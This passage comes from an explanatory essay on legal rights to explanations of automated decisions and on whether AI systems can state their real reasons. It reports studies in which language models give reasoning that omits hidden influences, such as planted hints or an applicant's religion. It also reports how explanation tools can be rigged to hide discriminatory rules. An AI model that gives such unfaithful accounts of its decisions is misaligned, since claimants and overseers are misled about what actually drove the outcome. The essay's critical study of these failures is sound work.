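Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when it would reveal one. The CJEU ruled that a member state cannot decide in advance that trade secrets outweigh access. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy should not be grounds for withholding everything. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

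In Houston, the judge let the software firm keep its code secret and said that the school district might have to give up its policy instead. The European solution is better for someone in CK's position, because a phone company that had to abandon its scoring system would still not owe her an explanation. But the European process is slow. CK won a final order in 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU was still telling the Vienna court how to interpret the law behind that order.

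CK was a hostile recipient, but European law has so far not restricted people's access to information for that reason. In a 2023 case, the CJEU held that a patient was entitled to a free copy of his dental records without explaining why he wanted it, even though he was considering a claim against his dentist.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might accuse someone collecting evidence for a lawsuit of such abuse. The same package would rewrite article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. A firm could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

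Neither change is law. The EU adopted the package's amendments to its AI legislation separately, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It left the privacy amendments for further negotiation. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the next step is a trilogue, a negotiation between the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission. The present article 22 remains in force until a new law passes.

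### Did the EU postpone article 86?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by humans with the help of AI. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which reproduces the Commission's current text, sets out three main conditions:

1. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, has made a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system.
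2. The system is one of those listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes systems for assessing benefit claims, screening job applicants and scoring credit. Article 86 leaves out the systems listed for critical infrastructure.
3. The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. She would have this right even if an official read a score and thought hard about the disability claim before refusing it. The agency would have to describe the main elements of the whole decision, including the official's part in it, as well as the system's role. That is closer to an ordinary statement of reasons than an account of the scoring system alone would be.

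Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc before the Act was adopted questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to an explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. Article 86 adds most for AI-assisted decisions, because many of them fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but not article 86. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which also appears in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

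But article 86 may not help people much yet. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. A claimant could answer that article 86 refers to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

A transitional rule is a more serious obstacle. Under the amended article 111(2), if a high-risk system was in use before the postponed chapter starts to apply, the Act binds its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. That includes every high-risk system in use today. The Act counts deployers as operators, and the rule expressly preserves only the ban on certain AI practices. On a literal reading, article 86 is in force, but nobody can yet use it against an existing system. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities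 have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

A court could read the transitional rule more narrowly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in the preamble that the rule spares providers extra obligations and certification while a system's design stays the same. An agency can tell a woman why she lost without redesigning the system, which is a good argument for exempting article 86 from the delay, though the rule's wording is against it.

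The postponed sections also include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them. So even someone with a right under article 86 may not know that one was used.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations under article 86 of the AI Act to meet the standard that the CJEU set for CK. It argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the court worked out what an explanation must contain from what the person needs it for, so an explanation under the AI Act should tell them enough to complain to the authority that enforces the Act. BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without being asked and, if they refuse to explain one, to give their reasons within a short deadline.

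The comparison is partly persuasive, but the GDPR gives people an express right to contest certain automated decisions, and article 86 of the AI Act does not. A person can complain to an authority that a company broke the AI Act, but her complaint may not change the decision. In June 2026 IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, were preparing joint guidelines that may clarify how the two laws fit together. They could adopt the guidelines by the end of the year.

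### Written reasons for couriers

The EU has gone further for people who work through apps, such as food delivery and taxi apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive of 2024 into national law. Under the directive, a platform must explain, orally or in writing, any decision an automated system took or supported, and provide a contact person the worker can discuss it with. If the decision restricts, suspends or closes the worker's account, or refuses payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account.

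The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, properly supported reply. This duty is very close to a public body's, except that it falls on a private company. It deliberately covers AI-assisted decisions too, because the directive requires a human to decide on account closures, and platforms would otherwise not have to explain them.

Borrowers have a similar but weaker right under the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment of a customer involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask a human for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and request a review. The word "involves" covers many more loan decisions than "solely" does.

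### Britain's "information about" a decision

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate significant decisions more freely, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. In return, article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, requires them to have safeguards that:

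- provide the person with information about the decision;
- let her make representations about it;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest it.

The organisation has to set up these safeguards for everyone affected, whereas under article 15 of the GDPR a person has to ask. But article 22C requires only "information about" decisions and does not mention reasons. A company might tell a customer that software rejected her application, explain how to appeal, and claim to have complied. That would be a poor reading of a provision meant to help people contest decisions, since she can hardly make useful representations about grounds she doesn't know. She can still use the UK version of article 15 to request meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account, but it does not bind them.

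Article 22C does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in making the decision. An official who reads the disability file, sees a score of 31 and agrees with it would probably meet that test, so the woman would get none of the four safeguards. When judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. That requirement should keep the safeguards in place when an official approves every recommendation in a few seconds, but it gives much less protection to someone whose official took the score seriously and could not explain it.

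A benefits claimant could still use ordinary administrative law and the benefits system's own rules on notices and appeals. In Britain, a job applicant rejected by a manager who relied on a score has no general right to reasons. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, which may include the score but not necessarily an explanation of it.

### American lenders have owed reasons since the 1970s

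The United States has no general law like the GDPR, but since 1976 its Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons to people they turn down. A lender normally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. If it refuses, it must send a statement of "specific reasons" or tell the applicant that she can request one. With some exceptions, the same duty applies when a lender closes an account or makes its terms worse. The duty applies whether a human or a machine made the decision.

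Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for their decisions. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, even if the applicant would not see why they matter. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score enough to be a principal reason, the notice must list the car's age.

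These reasons are faithful, meaning they match what produced the decision, but they can still be very uninformative. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time, or how long would have been enough. It also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A rejected applicant may get a true list of factors and still not know what she could do differently.

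In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that enforces these rules for many lenders, published guidance on complex models. The bureau said that a lender could not use an algorithm if this left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it also warned lenders against ticking the nearest box on its sample form when the form did not list the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

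The bureau withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The Act and Regulation B did not change, so lenders still owe specific reasons, even when they cannot explain their models. Lenders have less to fear from the regulator now that it no longer states this publicly, but a rejected borrower can make the same argument from the regulation.

Some states are extending the idea beyond credit. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to give the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. The legislature delayed it, then replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences an important decision, so a company cannot avoid it just by having a human sign off on the decision. After an adverse outcome, the company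 must describe the decision and the technology's role in it in plain language, and tell the person how to seek a correction or human review. This description could be much less useful than the principal reasons, because a rejected tenant might learn that the landlord used a screening score but not what lowered it.

Businesses must comply with California's new rules on automated decisions from the same day. The rules let people ask about the logic of the technology and how the business used its output, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A decision with human involvement falls outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

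### Canada asks for a justification, Australia for a notice

Canada's federal government has bound its own departments since 2019 with a Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It covers systems that make administrative decisions and systems that support a human who makes them. Except for systems with the lowest impact, a department that refuses a benefit or service must explain in plain language:

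- what role the system played;
- what data it used and where they came from;
- what criteria it applied to the person's data;
- what output it produced and how to interpret it;
- why the decision was justified, including the main factors that led to it.

The last item goes beyond what most laws on automated decisions require, because the department has to defend the result as well as describe the machine. But the directive is an internal government policy rather than a statute, and does not bind provincial governments or private firms.

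A federal bill that would have given Canadians a right to an explanation from companies died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Quebec already has such a right. Since September 2023, its businesses and public bodies have had to tell people when a decision was exclusively automated and, on request, give "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to it. People can also put their case to an employee who can review the decision. As in Britain, these rights don't apply if a human took a real part in the decision.

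Australia's approach is almost the opposite of Quebec's. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The rule also covers programs that contribute substantially and directly to a human's decision. Each organisation writes one statement for everybody and does not have to explain individual results. Robodebt's victims would have learned from such a policy that a computer was using their income data, but probably not that it had spread their wages evenly over the year.

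Australians can often request written reasons for federal decisions under a 1977 statute on judicial review. A 2018 case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, shows how automation could undermine that right. An official had used a template to generate a letter that seemed to waive interest on a taxpayer's debt. Two of the three judges held that there had been no decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The right to reasons applies only where there is a decision. Many Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own.

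### Against the ordinary duty to give reasons

| Law | Who must explain | What triggers the duty | What the person gets | Does it apply if a human signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Public bodies and firms | A solely automated decision with serious effects, and a request | The procedure and principles actually applied | Only if the score effectively decided |
| EU: AI Act, article 86 | Deployers of listed high-risk systems | A decision based on the system's output, and a request | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Yes |
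| EU: Platform Work Directive | Work platforms | A decision that an automated system took or supported | An explanation, with written reasons for the most serious decisions | Yes |
| UK: article 22C | Public bodies and firms | A solely automated significant decision | "Information about" the decision | Not if the human was meaningfully involved |
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | Refusal of credit or other adverse action | Specific principal reasons | Yes |
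| Colorado: SB 26-189 (from 2027) | Firms using the technology | An adverse outcome that the technology materially influenced | A description of the decision and the technology's role | Yes |
| Quebec | Public bodies and firms | An exclusively automated decision, and a request for details | Reasons, main factors and parameters | No |
| Canada: federal directive | Federal departments | A refusal that a system made or supported | An explanation and a justification | Yes |
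| Australia: Privacy Act (from 10 December 2026) | Public bodies and many firms | Use of software in significant decisions | A general notice | Yes |

The clearest advance over the ordinary duty is that many of these laws bind private firms. CK had no legal claim to a phone contract, and the company could have refused her for no reason if a member of staff had made the decision. The teacher in *Roth* lost for lack of a legal claim to the job. But under the GDPR, a person is entitled to an explanation because an organisation used her data to make an automated decision that seriously affected her, whether or not she had a legal claim to what she was refused.

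The right to an explanation oddly depends on whether a machine made the decision. A woman rejected by software can demand an explanation from a company that would owe her none if a prejudiced manager had rejected her. One defence of this difference is that software can repeat the same mistake thousands of times and is harder to question than a manager. Those are reasons for stricter rules on software, but weak reasons for letting a firm escape the rules by adding a manager who is nearly as hard to question.

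The new rights require less justification of the result than the ordinary duty does. Dun & Bradstreet had to tell CK how it arrived at her score, but the ruling did not require it to show that the score was a sensible way to predict whether she would pay ten euros a month. It could comply by disclosing a foolish criterion, unless the criterion broke another rule, such as a ban on discrimination. Under the ordinary duty, an American agency has to show a rational connection between the facts and its choice, and an English official has to address the main issues in dispute.

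In the disability case, the woman might learn from an accurate GDPR explanation that the system used her age, her diagnosis and the physiotherapist's report, and that a lower estimate of how long she could stand would have changed the result. She might still not learn why the agency rejected her own doctor's estimate, which is what she most needs to know.

A public body usually has to comply with both sets of rules, so the woman can ask for the explanation of the system and still insist on a proper statement of reasons. Applicants to private firms often have only the newer rights. If an official refuses her claim himself and then has a language model write the letter, the laws on automated decisions generally do not help her, and she can rely only on the ordinary duty to give reasons. Article 22 does not apply because a human made the decision, and article 86 does not apply because he did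 not base it on the model's output.

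## Can an AI system state the real reasons for its decision?

European law obliges a credit agency to describe the procedure it "actually applied" to someone's data, and American law obliges a lender to name factors it really scored. Both duties depend on somebody being able to find out what produced the result. How far that is possible depends on the kind of system. A scoring model turns facts about a person into a number, and an institution that wants reasons has to work them out separately. Even an honest institution usually has several true reasons to choose from. A language model writes its own reasons in fluent sentences, but they may have little to do with how it reached the result.

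### Refused by four hundredths of a point

Suppose a city gives grants to small businesses. Its software marks each applicant between 0 and 1 on the state of her accounts (a), the local jobs she would create (b) and her environmental plan (c), and then combines the marks:

S = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c

The city approves a grant if S reaches 0.60. A baker gets 0.6 for her accounts, 0.4 for jobs and 0.7 for her plan. Her score is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.56, so the city turns her down.

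Anyone can read this formula and check the sum, yet the baker still can't get a single answer to the question of why she lost. The city might give her a counterfactual explanation and tell her which marks would have had to be higher. She is 0.04 short. Dividing 0.04 by each weight shows how much each mark would have had to rise by itself:

- accounts: 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 0.08, so a mark of 0.68 would have been enough;
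- jobs: 0.04 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.13, so a mark of about 0.53;
- environmental plan: 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.20, so a mark of 0.90.

All three explanations are true. So are many combinations, such as 0.64 for accounts together with 0.47 for jobs. The city could always report the smallest change, which here is the change to her accounts. But a bakery may need years to improve its accounts and only a weekend to rewrite its environmental plan, so the smallest numerical change may not be the easiest to make.

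The city might instead use feature attribution, which divides a system's output among its inputs and shows how much each one raised or lowered it. This requires a reference case, because her accounts can only have lowered her score in comparison with some other set of accounts. For a weighted sum like the city's, the calculation is:

contribution = weight × (applicant's mark − reference mark)

Two reference cases give the baker two different main reasons:

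| Reference marks (a, b, c) | Accounts | Jobs | Plan | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0 | Too few jobs |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.04 | Weak accounts |

The first reference case could be an all-round good applicant, and the second a typical successful shop, with excellent accounts and few staff. Both comparisons are sensible, and in each row the contributions add up exactly to the gap between the reference case's score and the baker's. But the city chooses the reference case, and that choice determines which reason the baker is given. If officials suspect that they misread her accounts, they can use the first comparison and tell her that she offered too few jobs. She will then have no cause to check how they read the accounts.

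The official commentary on Regulation B gives American lenders a similar choice. They can find the principal reasons for a rejection by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants.

### When nobody can read the formula

Many scoring models use dozens or hundreds of inputs. In the more complex ones, the effect of each input depends on the others, so engineers have no short list of weights to read. They therefore run separate explanation software after the decision. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP.

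LIME builds a simple weighted sum that approximates the complex model for one person and others very similar to them. The approximation fails for people who are less similar, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following the rest of it. LIME's weights for one rejected borrower may therefore be wrong for the next.

SHAP adapts a method for splitting a joint bill. In Babic and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs $20. If Alice books, she pays $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books, he pays $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50. SHAP similarly averages over the orders in which a model's inputs could enter the calculation.

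These methods were designed to help engineers, who want to know what is wrong with their model. A bank that has refused someone a loan has a different interest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that the bank expects her to use the explanation against it, so it has no incentive to give her real insight. They then show how many opportunities it has to avoid doing so:

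- **The explanation method.** Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and the same prediction.
- **The counterfactual.** In a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, every individual had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- **The model.** Two models that agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions about diabetes could give different reasons for a prediction they shared.
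- **The reference data.** In a small constructed example with two groups of people, comparing someone with everybody instead of her own group moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to another.

The baker's problem gets worse as models become more complex. She could at least redo the city's calculation with a different reference case, which a borrower can't do with an opaque model.

A sensible-looking attribution also doesn't show that the model is any good. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on breast cancer data until it was 96 per cent accurate, then trained the same kind of model on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

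They conclude that a complicated model has no unique, true reason for a decision. This is right, but some explanations are still better than others. If the city told the baker that 0.62 for her accounts would have been enough, the city would be wrong, because that would bring her only to 0.57. Anyone who can run the system can check a counterfactual by entering the changed data. It is much harder to check whether the institution left out a more embarrassing explanation.

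### True explanations that hide something

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a woman who is refused a loan. The lender tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, and she gets the loan two years later. But the system would also have accepted her at once if she had been a man. The lender had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, which would have favoured the one about her sex, but he withheld it.

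Hinns and colleagues count this as cherry-picking because the lender did not give her the explanation that his own stated rule ranked first. They used a model that predicts income from census data to test whether an auditor could catch it. For each person, explanation software generated ten counterfactuals, and a fictional provider avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had all the code the provider had disclosed.

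The auditor's success depended on the provider's stated rule. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the person's real data, the auditor could see that he often had not. When he claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no violations in the first ten cases and only eight in 100. Many counterfactuals change the same number of facts, so the provider could usually find a harmless one that ranked as high as the one he wanted to hide. An individual applicant, who normally sees one explanation, would have had almost no chance of catching him.

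A provider can also benefit from chance, because the software searches partly at random. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs with and without the ban on sensitive factors. In 25 pairs, the censored explanations needed fewer changes on average than the uncensored ones, so an auditor who judged them by that standard would have preferred them. A provider can also look at all the candidate explanations before announcing a rule that ranks his favourite highest. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more faith in fixing the procedure beforehand than in detecting abuse afterwards. The city could do this by publishing its reference case before anyone applies for a grant. Officials could then no longer choose a reason with a particular baker in mind, though the chosen reason would be no truer than the alternatives.

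An institution can also make the explanation software produce false reasons. LIME and SHAP explain a model's decision by running the model on altered versions of a person's data, many of which could not describe a real person. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected this unrealistic data and applied a harmless rule to it, while applying a discriminatory rule to realistic data. The explanation software therefore mostly reported the harmless rule. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack with models that decide using only a protected characteristic, such as race. The attack makes LIME and SHAP report irrelevant features as the most important.

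The same work also presents a measure called AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. AXE is useful against a known attack, but mathematical results suggest that no such measure can detect all manipulation. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports proofs that an institution can make a discriminatory model look fair even to outsiders who see all its predictions, as long as they rely on explanations and do not inspect the model itself. It also cites work showing that detecting such manipulation can be computationally intractable.

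Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who is allowed to run the system should ignore the institution's explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by checking whether it treats men and women alike when their finances are the same.

All of these are laboratory demonstrations. In the court cases from Idaho, Houston and Wisconsin, the institutions withheld their methods or did not understand them, but nobody showed that they had faked an explanation. Cherry-picking is probably the more realistic danger, because it requires no special engineering and an official may do it without considering it dishonest. Even an honestly chosen explanation may not help the person who receives it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a true counterfactual is rarely sufficient grounds for overturning a decision.

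### Why fluent reasons may not be the real ones

A language model produces text piece by piece, using a long numerical calculation for each piece. The text does not record the steps of that calculation. The model has also learned from human writing how refusals and approvals usually read, so it can write a convincing letter for either decision.

If a model gives its decision before its reasons, the reasons cannot have caused the decision. Many models instead write out their reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model uses this text as input for what it writes next, so the text can affect the answer, but it may not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a path from the question through the written reasoning to the answer from a shortcut straight from the question to the answer. When the model takes the shortcut, the written reasoning may look plausible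 and agree with the answer without having produced it.

The paper breaks faithfulness down into three properties:

1. **Sufficiency:** the reasoning is enough to determine the answer.
2. **Completeness:** the reasoning contains everything in the question that affected the answer.
3. **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose a model refuses the woman with the back condition after writing a paragraph about the ten-minute rule and the physiotherapist's report. That paragraph may be sufficient, since anyone who accepted it would refuse her. But if her age also influenced the decision, the paragraph is incomplete, and she would not know there was anything else to object to.

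In 2023, researchers began tampering with models' reasoning to test whether it was necessary for the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the main techniques. A tester can make the model answer without reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning was probably unnecessary. A tester can also reword the reasoning while keeping its meaning. A change in the answer would then suggest that something other than the meaning mattered.

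The results varied by task, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes evidence that larger models were especially likely to fail. The paper also reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. A stronger model can do more without writing anything down, which may be why its written reasoning matters less. This is awkward for government agencies because many of their decisions simply apply a rule, and a capable model has the least need to write out its reasoning for such tasks. In some tests, models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

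### Planting a hint

Tampering with the written reasoning shows whether it affects the answer, but not whether it leaves something out. To test for omissions, researchers plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the question, or reordered multiple-choice options to favour one position. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning discussed the subject of the question without mentioning these influences.

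In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, planted hints for two models that reason at length before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models acknowledged the influence of some types of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another early comparison, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. However, that comparison used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

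All of these models are now old, and planted hints are artificial, since a benefits office does not normally put the answer in the file. The tests show only that a model can use something without mentioning it. They don't measure how often this happens with an ordinary application.

Tests of whether a model states its real reasons can overestimate how much it discloses if they check only the "thinking" that some models write before answering. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* separates this thinking from the final answer, because a model may mention an influence in one and omit it from the other. A claimant would usually see only the final letter, which could give incomplete reasons even if the model's thinking mentioned every influence on the decision.

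### The same debts, two opposite decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to a real decision. They had seven language models screen job applicants, approve loans and admit students. The files were 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic student applications.

Software produced two versions of each file that differed in one detail, such as a name, a pronoun or a sentence about religion. The researchers recorded the detail as a hidden influence if changing it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the models gave it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. Mentioning the applicant's religion while summarising the file did not count as giving it as a reason.

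Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in the sentence about religious affiliation. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio in both explanations, but treated it as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approved one. Across all the loan applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4 per cent of the responses gave religion as a reason.

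Most of the other hidden influences were similar in size, at about 1.5 to 6 points. Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans. Some influences were unrelated to gender or race. Two models approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, which would matter to applicants who fill in the form without help and write the way they speak.

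For most applicants, these details probably made no difference, and the stated financial reasons may have been accurate. But a rejected borrower cannot tell whether she is one of the exceptions. Her letter would cite correct figures about her debts, and she might spend her appeal arguing about a ratio that would not have led the model to reject someone else.

The method has weaknesses. Changing a name may change more than the researchers intended, and the method cannot detect an influence that nobody thought to test. It also relies on a separate AI model to judge whether each response gave the detail as a reason. That model's judgements matched those of human reviewers 84 per cent of the time. When it erred, it tended to find a mention where people saw none, which would lead the study to miss hidden influences rather than report false ones. The researchers also instructed one model to apply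 certain biases, either openly or secretly. Their method caught 85 per cent of the secret biases and never mistook an open one for a secret one.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such details far more often than the others. It discussed one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of its initial responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions it would note a person's background and call it irrelevant. The study counts this denial as a mention, so it could miss cases where the background affected the decision anyway. Training a model to reason at length did not obviously help. On the loan task, one such model had as many hidden influences as a similar model without that training.

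### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

Since a counterfactual explanation may satisfy the GDPR, asking a language model for one directly would be convenient. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tried this with seven models on tasks simple enough to check completely. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether she earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's answer for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where it switched from no to yes.

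They then asked each model what change to the person's details would have reversed its prediction. On the income task, an average of 97 per cent of the suggested changes worked, but many were much larger than necessary. On a similar task about house prices, the model o3 often suggested the biggest house the researchers allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That answer is true but nearly useless, because it doesn't show how much smaller a change would have been enough.

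When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the success rate on the income task fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Most of the suggested changes were too small. More capable models did not do consistently better. If a benefits agency relied on such an answer, it might tell a claimant that one more medical report would have been enough when the model would have rejected her claim anyway. The agency could avoid this by running the model repeatedly on altered files to find the smallest change itself, instead of asking the model to describe its own behaviour.

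Newer models may do better on these tests, but that does not make them easier to oversee in general. The UK AI Security Institute's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch an advanced system's misbehaviour, whether from its actions or its written reasoning, are weakening.

### People misreport their motives too

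In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings and say why. The pairs were identical, but people strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. This closely resembles the test in which language models favoured an option because of its place in the list. The federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment likewise did not mention the personal details that had swayed them.

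Some philosophers argue that critics hold machines to a double standard. A human brain is largely a black box too. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, but when someone asks her why, she gives a few sentences about his income. People usually accept that answer without demanding an account of what happened in her neurons. These philosophers conclude that if a short, simplified reason is good enough from her, it should be good enough from software.

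The argument works against anyone who insists on tracing every step inside a machine, since no official could meet that demand. But it treats a stated reason only as a report about the past. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that giving a reason also changes what people do next, because they often try to think and act in ways that fit the explanation they gave. Suppose an official tells the woman with the back condition that he preferred the physiotherapist because her examination was more recent. He may not have compared the dates, but after giving this reason he may start comparing them in later cases, and the reason then becomes a true account of how he decides. Schauer argued that stating a reason lets other people hold the official to it, and on this view the official also holds himself to it.

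When explanation software reports that the baker offered too few jobs, the weights in the scoring model stay the same. Similarly, a language model that writes a refusal letter normally starts the next claim as if it had never written the letter. People who read the letter may still assume that somebody stands by the reason, because that is what such sentences usually mean when a person writes them.

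The reply does not show that every official's reasons are better than a machine's. The paper claims only that people frequently regulate themselves in this way, and an official with a monthly quota may soon forget his letter. An agency could also partly make up for what the machine lacks by storing the reasons given in earlier cases and feeding the relevant ones into each new decision. Katz and Zamir found that language models followed instructions rigidly, so this might produce more consistent decisions than a busy office does. The agency would then have to keep regulating the machine's decisions itself.

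In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) argue that the law uses reasons to put pressure on human decision-makers, who care what others think of them. A machine has no reputation to lose, so requiring it to explain its decisions does not make them more careful in that way. They warn that the explanation can still lead people to trust the system, even though that trust may be undeserved.

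An AI system's stated reasons are easier to test than an official's. An agency can run a model on 2,500 files twice, changing one sentence in each file for the second run, to see whether that sentence affects the decisions. This wouldn't work with an official, who would notice the repetition and remember his earlier answers. The official may therefore be more likely to follow his stated reasons, but incomplete reasons are easier to detect in a model, provided someone runs the test.

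Babic and colleagues would stop looking for a machine's real reasons. In their view, LIME and SHAP are meant to explain decisions but can at most justify them, so we would do better to ask openly whether the system's decisions are justified. They compare this with an American appeals court, which asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without investigating the judge's real motives. Doctors likewise prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it is safe and effective, although nobody fully understands how it works.

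This is persuasive for judging a system as a whole. A city can defend the weights in its grant formula without knowing anything about the baker. It is less persuasive for judging one decision, because a refusal can be justified on paper even when an improper factor decided it, as the two identical sets of debts show. One of Babic and colleagues' own examples supports this objection. They imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it marks down patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding a system does not always make people trust it. But the patients would not know to distrust the algorithm if they could not see the rule about the cars.

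## How much must a person be told to contest a decision, and what may be held back?

What people need to know to contest a decision depends on what went wrong. Seeing the rule about red sports cars would not help a patient whose hospital had recorded the wrong blood group. At first, only the institution has the information that would show what went wrong.

Most challenges rest on one of four grounds. For the baker whom the city refused a grant, they might look like this:

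| Ground | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | The city recorded fewer jobs than she promised | The data it recorded about her, and something to check them against |
| A wrong or unlawful rule | The formula takes marks off foreign owners | The criteria and how much each one counts |
| A relevant matter ignored | Nobody considered her contract to supply local schools | A list of what the city took into account |
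| Unequal treatment | A rival with the same marks got a grant | Results for similar applicants |

The baker can easily recognise a factual error, because she knows her business better than the city does. She will probably need help to recognise an unlawful rule, and she cannot discover unequal treatment from her own file.

### Two missing jobs

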